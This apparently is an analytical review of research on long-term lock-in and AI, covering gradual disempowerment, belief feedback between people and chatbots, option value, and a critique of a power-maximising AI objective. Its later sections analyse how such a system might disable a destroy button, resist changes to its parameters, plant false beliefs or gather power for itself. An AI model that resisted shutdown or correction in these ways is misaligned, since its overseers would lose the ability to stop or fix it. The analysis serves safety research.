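He also questions whether extinction is the one event whose effects are sure to last. If humans died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. If those civilisations were as good as ours, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less than it seems.

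### Doubts about permanence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that this century may be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their own societies. He thinks competition between societies is the source most likely to remain, because governments with advanced technology could still attack each other.

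Competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained an overwhelming lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up space, or if attacks stopped being worthwhile. If competition continued, it could still make the future predictable. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, expects it to fill the world with beings who work nearly all the time just to survive. Karnofsky therefore distinguishes a future that governments fix as they choose, one that competition makes predictable, and one in which real change continues. He is far from confident about any of this, and thinks most of his case for the century's importance would hold without lock-in.

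Karnofsky argues that a society will probably become locked in if it has enough time, as do Finnveden and colleagues. If the chance of lock-in is 0.1% a year, for example, the total chance is 63% within a thousand years and over 99% within five thousand. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. But this reasoning assumes that locked-in states hardly ever end. If they also had a 0.1% chance of ending each year, society would spend only half its time in them over the long run.

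### Losing control without a plan

In all these cases, somebody tries to keep power or preserve their values. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no person or AI system tries to seize power.

Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore have to attract workers and satisfy customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Ideas that destroy the communities that hold them tend to die out. If AI systems replaced people in these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people.

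A government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens and can become less responsive to them. The same might happen to a government that was funded by the profits of AI companies and used AI systems to staff its police force.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say over where society is heading. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

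When governments try to correct the economy, or voters try to correct the government, the remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, a state that supports people who have lost their jobs gains power over them just when it needs them less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that urgent, emotional issues crowd out slow ones, so governments lose the expertise to plan ahead.

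Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or influence may organise, vote for restrictions or rebel, which could halt or reverse the slide. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would be strong enough to stop the slide. It would help to track the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. Jedlička seems right that the outcome is less predictable than a steady decline, though a violent conflict could also end with the winner locking in their rule.

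### Feedback between people and language models

Beliefs might also become fixed through everyday use of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) modelled one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone receives new but imprecise evidence in each round. The AI combines people's beliefs and reports the result, and people then update their beliefs.

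People treat the AI's report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. In a group of N, confidence is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ each time it passes from the AI to everyone else and back. If this factor exceeds 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially and outweighs new evidence, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. With 100 people, this happens even if both trust levels are just above 0.1.

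The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because the error it guarantees may be small. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's beliefs more than their own.

They then ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. For each of four topics from an online debating forum, the authority summarized everyone's opinions, and the simulated people updated their views. Opinions varied at first but converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the simulated people were copies of one model, were told to consult the authority, and received no new evidence, so the simulation is weak evidence of how quickly real people would converge.

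The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, although the effect of one update mostly disappeared on other measures. When they followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two declines were statistically significant. They don't know why variety fell, and people can ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without changing what they believe.

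More recent studies are also mixed. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that the code people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science website, had become more alike in wording but not in its approach to the problems. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups repeatedly revised stories. Groups of only AI systems lost diversity, while groups that included people kept a better balance between diversity and creativity.

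Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people whose personal AI assistants pull them towards the values they used to have. In each step, a person moves a fraction w of the way towards the values that suit current conditions, and a fraction a of the way towards the assistant's picture of them. The assistant updates that picture by a fraction m of the gap. If conditions change at a steady speed and we leave out the influence of other people, the equations imply that the person ends up this many steps behind:

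(1 + a/m)/w

With w = 0.1 and no assistant, the person is 10 steps behind. With a = 0.2, an assistant that learns quickly (m = 0.2) increases the gap to 20 steps, and one that learns slowly (m = 0.01) increases it to 210. If the assistant never learns, the gap keeps growing. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend assistants that adapt as people change. However, even a gap of 210 steps is a delay rather than lock-in. The model also assumes that people should move towards values that suit current conditions, but under an unjust regime, falling behind might be an advantage.

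The two models seem to have opposite implications for developers. In Qiu and colleagues' model, an AI that learns nothing from its users (λ₁ = 0) can't create a feedback loop, while in Tomašev and colleagues' model, such an AI holds people back the most. The difference is that the first AI is a shared authority on a question of fact, and the second is a personal assistant that reflects one person's values. A chatbot that millions of people consult about both facts and values could have either problem.

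## Does maximising long-run power prevent lock-in?

A system that maximised Heitzig and Potham's score, L, would have a reason to avoid any lock-in that left people able to attain fewer goals. For example, if a deed of sale binds every later council, P is lower in each period when those councils could otherwise have decided what to do with the river. Economists have studied the value of keeping such choices open since the 1960s, mostly as "option value".

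### Option value

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the economist Claude Henry each examined irreversible decisions by people who expect to learn more later. Suppose the council can drain a marsh for farmland or preserve it. Draining it yields 2 now and 12 later, and can't be undone. Preserving it yields nothing now, but the council will later learn whether the preserved marsh is worth 20, perhaps because a medicinal plant grows there, or 0. Both values are equally likely, and the council can still gain 12 by draining the marsh then.

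| Plan | Now | Later, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain now | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Preserve, without ever learning what the marsh is worth | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Preserve, then learn what it is worth | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If the council never learns what the marsh is worth, it has to use the average, which is 10. It would then drain the marsh later for 12, so it might as well do so now. If it does learn, it keeps the marsh when it is worth 20 and drains it for 12 when it is worth 0, which gives 16 on average.

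The option value is 16 minus 12, or 4. In general, it is the average of the best result in each case, minus the highest average result that any single choice gives. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that it is never negative and doesn't depend on risk aversion. It is zero if nothing the council could learn would change its decision, as when the marsh will turn out to be worth either 9 or 11. Fisher also shows that it is the same quantity as what a firm gains from being able to postpone building a factory.

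The council gives up 2 now if it preserves the marsh, so preserving is worthwhile only if the chance of learning in time is above one half. Preserving must also be worthwhile after discounting. If later benefits have a weight of γ, preserving gives 16γ and draining gives 2 + 12γ, so preserving is better only if γ is above one half. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the weight falls below one half after 35 years, so a council that expected to wait longer than that for an answer would drain the marsh now.

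*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that when a planner can choose how much to develop, the prospect of learning usually favours caution, but may not if people are very unwilling to accept uneven benefits over time. The parameter η in Heitzig and Potham's formula expresses a similar unwillingness, which can outweigh option value. If the numbers in the table were bits of P, with η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, L would be 2 for draining now and 0 for preserving and learning, because preserving leaves people with nothing in the first period. This example is harsher than most real cases, because a choice that people can still make later usually adds to their power now.

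### Unknown tastes

The council in this example knows what it wants and lacks only facts, but later people may also want different things. In *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962, final version 1964), Koopmans considered choices that leave room for preferences to change. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an option from it later. They never prefer part of a menu to the whole, and they may prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Kreps also assumed that if adding an option doesn't improve a menu, adding it after the menu has been expanded doesn't either. He proved that such people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes and valued each menu by its best option under each possible taste.

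For example, suppose Ada's heirs are equally likely to prefer growing barley or keeping sheep. Whichever they prefer is worth 10 to them, and the other is worth 4. Land fit for only one of these is worth 7 on average, while land fit for both is worth 10.

Heitzig and Potham's measure deals with unknown tastes in much the same way, because it adds up people's capabilities for many possible goals. A system that maximised it would tend to keep the land fit for both uses, provided both were among those goals.

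But some kinds of lock-in don't reduce P. A council that abolishes voting and always rejects the proposal has locked in the result, yet with ζ = 2 its P is higher than under majority rule, because predictability raises P. Passing the river from family to family in a fixed order for ever need not lower P in any period either. At most, maximising L would prevent the kinds of lock-in that disempower people.

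People also sometimes want fewer options. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, as a recovering alcoholic might by keeping no alcohol in the house. Similarly, a society could want to make it impossible to bring back slavery. Maximising L can favour such a ban, since slavery disempowers its victims.

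### A loss 500 periods away

Discounting weakens the protection against lock-in even when the lock-in does reduce power. Suppose P is 0 in every period of an endless future, and an action would permanently lower it by 3 bits after t periods. With η = ρ = 1, each period before the loss adds its weight to the discounted sum, and each period after the loss adds 8 times its weight. The action therefore lowers L by log2(1 + 7γ^t).

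Heitzig and Potham propose a "soft" maximiser because their measure may miss something important. This system usually takes higher-scoring actions but sometimes takes lower-scoring ones. The odds in favour of the higher-scoring of two actions are 2^(βD) to 1, where D is the difference between their scores and β sets how strongly the system favours higher scores. The table uses β = 5, as in their 2025 simulation, and assumes that the only alternative is to do nothing.

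| Periods until the loss | Fall in L, γ = 0.99 | Odds of avoiding the action | Fall in L, γ = 0.999 | Odds of avoiding the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 33,000 to 1 | 3 | 33,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 570 to 1 | 2.9 | 21,000 to 1 |
| 500 | 0.065 | 1.25 to 1 | 2.4 | 4,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 1.002 to 1 | 1.8 | 580 to 1 |

If the loss was 500 periods away, the system would take the harmful action 44% of the time with γ = 0.99 and about once in 4,000 times with γ = 0.999.

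A system that always took the best action would avoid the loss in both cases if nothing else was at stake. But with γ = 0.99, one extra bit of P in each of the first ten periods would make it accept the permanent loss. With γ = 0.999, no gain during the first 500 periods, however large, could make up for the loss.

These results conflict with a claim in the 2026 paper. Heitzig and Potham write that delays leave the ratios between the probabilities of the system's actions unchanged, and that this discourages disempowerment in the far future too. The ratios do stay the same if a delay lowers every action's score by the same amount. But postponing the harm from only one action can change them, because the periods before the harm also count. If those periods added nothing to the sum, the loss would still lower L by 3 bits after 500 periods, but they would add nothing only if everyone were all-powerful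 until then.

The length of a period matters as much as γ. The loss in the example is five centuries away if each period is a year, but about eight minutes away if each period is a second. A system that acts daily would need a γ of about 0.99997 to discount the future as slowly as one that acts yearly with a γ of 0.99.

### Confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham also worked out what their system would do in several simple situations. In one, it decides how often to ask for confirmation before an irreversible act. With the 10% error rate and the γ_h of 0.99 from the earlier example, it asks for one confirmation, although the 2025 version gave two for the same numbers. By their formula, it asks for none if the error rate is 1% and two if it is 30%. The formula also gives none at 49%, because someone who makes that many mistakes will often fail to confirm a correct order.

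This calculation assumes that the system considers only the person's present power. Confirmation also protects people only from slips. A ruler who wants to make his power permanent will confirm the order as often as the system asks. The system would then refuse only if it gave enough weight to everyone else's loss, and whether it does depends on γ and ξ.

The second result applies when a perfectly rational person doesn't know how the system will behave and the system can commit to a plan. Heitzig and Potham prove that the system can do no better than commit to the plan it would have followed anyway. The commitment usually raises L, because the person can then rely on the system's behaviour when making their own plans. A simple example is a machine that labels its buttons and always does what the labels say.

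A binding promise is a small lock-in. It does no harm in the proof because the system's model includes everything that can happen, so the plan already contains a response to every event. In reality, something may happen that nobody thought of, and then the system would have been better off keeping its choice open. Dekel and colleagues' theory is partly about such unforeseen events.

### Pausing and destroying the system

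Another simple case is about whether the system would let people switch it off. A person has y bits of power while the system is running and fewer, x, while it isn't. The system can enable a pause button and a destroy button, and each working button gives the person one more bit. The system assigns probability p to the person pausing it in each period and probability q to the person destroying it.

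Heitzig and Potham conclude that the system will usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button, because destroying the system would make the person's loss permanent. In their numerical example, with y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, the system allows pausing if p is below about 1/11 and the chance that the person would destroy it is more than negligible.

That threshold doesn't follow from their formula for L. With ξ = η = 1, a period in which the person has y bits should add 2^(−y) to the sum, but the appendix uses 1/y. With the correct term, the system enables the pause button instead of disabling both buttons only if

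γp(2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

If the system's help is worth 10 bits, as in their example, p must be below about 0.1%. The limit is 3% if the help is worth 5 bits and 34% if it is worth 2 bits. The system therefore becomes less likely to allow a pause as people come to depend on it more. This is worrying because people who depend heavily on a system may have the most need to stop it if it goes wrong.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system's model could include a chance that the system stops working, which would give it a reason not to let people become too dependent on it. The model could also include a chance that the system becomes corrupted and starts to minimise people's power. Heitzig and Potham don't analyse how this would affect the buttons, but it would probably make the destroy button more acceptable, since people could use it to stop a corrupted system.

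### The gridworld test

Heitzig and Potham report only one experiment, the 2025 simulation in which a robot learned to unlock a door for a person in all five training runs. The objective can therefore lead a robot to help a person in a small world.

We can learn very little from the simulation about lock-in or later generations. It had only one person, so the robot could not trade one person's power against another's, and nobody was born or died. Opening the door helped the person soon and did no harm later, so the robot never had to choose between present and future power. With γ = 0.99, power 69 steps ahead counted half as much as present power. Sixty-nine steps is a long time when crossing a small grid but short compared with the history of a society.

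A more informative test would let the robot make the first group of people much more powerful by permanently blocking a door that a later group needed. Researchers could vary the delay, the size of the later group and γ. Heitzig and Potham call for experiments in large environments with real people, and for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

### Is the objective itself a lock-in?

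If a system that maximised L became too powerful to replace, its designers would have decided, perhaps permanently, how much the least powerful count, how quickly the weight of later people falls, who counts as a person and which goals are on the list. Using L only as a condition on what an assistant may do would not avoid this, because the condition contains the same parameters.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the system to protect its own existence and functioning, since people would lose its help if it stopped. A powerful system that has a fixed goal and guards against its own removal closely resembles the AI-enforced constitution that Forethought's essay on path-dependence describes as a way to make values last indefinitely.

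It could also resist changes to its parameters. Suppose people decide to raise γ from 0.99 to 0.999. The new system would refuse a permanent loss starting 500 periods from now in exchange for one extra bit in each of the first ten periods. The old system would accept that trade, so the change is a mistake by its objective. Heitzig and Potham also warn that their system might give people false beliefs about one another if this increased their total power, and that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. Either could make it harder for people to agree on a change and carry it out.

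One defence is that the formula leaves people to decide what to do with their power. It doesn't commit them to a religion, an economic system or a form of government, so it locks in much less than a detailed constitution would. Another defence is that being able to change the system is itself a kind of power, so it should count as part of the power being maximised.

How much the system would value people's ability to change its parameters depends on the list of goals. Calculated with the old parameters, refusing the trade above lowers L by about 0.003 bits. If a person can already attain 1,000 goals, and changing the parameters counts as one more, the ability to change them adds only 0.0014 bits. This is less than the loss, so the system should prevent the change. But if people can combine changing the parameters with any of their other goals, as they can with the pause button, the ability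 adds one bit and the system should allow the change. The designers would have to make sure that the list included these combinations.

Defenders can also argue that every powerful system needs some objective, and that leaving values open is risky too. Forethought notes that failing to lock in one's values can seem reckless, because a fascist regime might later take over. But a fascist could use the same argument against allowing a return to democracy, so it doesn't show that anyone in particular should fix the parameters.

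A system that maximises long-run power could itself cause lock-in, because its objective isn't neutral. The way the objective treats votes, suffering and population size would affect people's lives for as long as the system was in control. Whether this became lock-in would depend less on the formula than on how much power the system had and whether people could replace it.

### Ways to keep it open to change

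Designers could average over several values of each parameter instead of choosing one. If the system averages the weights given by γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, the loss in 500 periods lowers L by 2.3 bits, almost as much as with 0.999 alone. Weitzman made a similar argument for averaging present values when the right discount rate is uncertain. However, a plan that is best now may no longer be best later, because the average discount rate is lower for more distant periods. Designers would also still have to choose which values to average.

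Letting people outside the system revise its parameters goes further, but only if the system can't stop them. A sunset clause, which would end the system's authority on a fixed date unless people renewed it, would put the burden on those who want to keep it. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary.

By Heitzig and Potham's own analysis, though, their system would probably treat an expiry date as it treats the destroy button, so people would need a way to enforce the date that the system couldn't disable. The system's model would also have to continue beyond that date, because otherwise a loss of power that began the next day wouldn't affect its score.

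*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests starting with short commitments and extending them when people see a reason to. For example, the country that leads in AI could pause development for one month, then decide whether it needs another. Representatives of every country could meet for a month to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI, and adopt a temporary one for a year if they needed more time. Each decision would draw on what people had learned since the last one.

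In a reply to MacAskill's post, Jacob Watts objected that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, could gradually lead to lock-in. He also pointed out that rulers who extend their power have a constant motive to do so, while it is less clear why people who have paused to reflect would keep wanting more time. Another commenter worried that supporters of rapid AI development would oppose even a short pause if they expected it to become a long one. Requiring wider agreement for each extension than for the last might reduce the risk of gradual lock-in, but would also make it harder to continue a pause that people still needed.

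### What openness entrenches

MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a society on course for an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future should be like. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares it to a good education, which helps teenagers who don't yet know what they want to do with their lives. He contrasts it with solving only the most urgent problems one at a time, and with planning an ideal society, since past ideals often look terrible to later generations. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and ways of making decisions in which better arguments win over time.

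The list includes both keeping a wide range of futures possible and making these arrangements hard to overturn, but the two can conflict. A society that wants to keep many futures possible has to permanently deny power to anyone who would rule them out, including a majority that has thought carefully and wants to settle some question for good. People would also have to decide who counts as a threat to openness, and they could use that decision to protect their own position.

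MacAskill accepts that some values may have to prevail over others. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he writes that if lock-in will happen either way, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". The post criticises him for paying too little attention to individual conscience. The criticism is relevant to lock-in because someone whose faith or way of life depends on a lasting commitment may not regard constant moral exploration as neutral.

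Keeping every option open can also mean giving up good permanent safeguards. Option value depends on later people making good use of what they learn. Suppose the council learns what the marsh is worth but still makes the wrong choice with probability e. It loses 8 if it drains a valuable marsh and 12 if it keeps a worthless one, so preserving the marsh is worth 16 − 10e on average. If e is above 20%, this is less than the 14 from draining it now.

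The same reasoning can favour a permanent ban. Suppose there is a 1% chance that banning a certain weapon is a mistake, and a 10% chance that a bad government will repeal a justified ban if it can. If the two errors are equally harmful, making the ban permanent is better. Permanently fixing γ or a list of goals is much harder to justify this way, because people still disagree about γ and any list will leave out goals that nobody has thought of yet.
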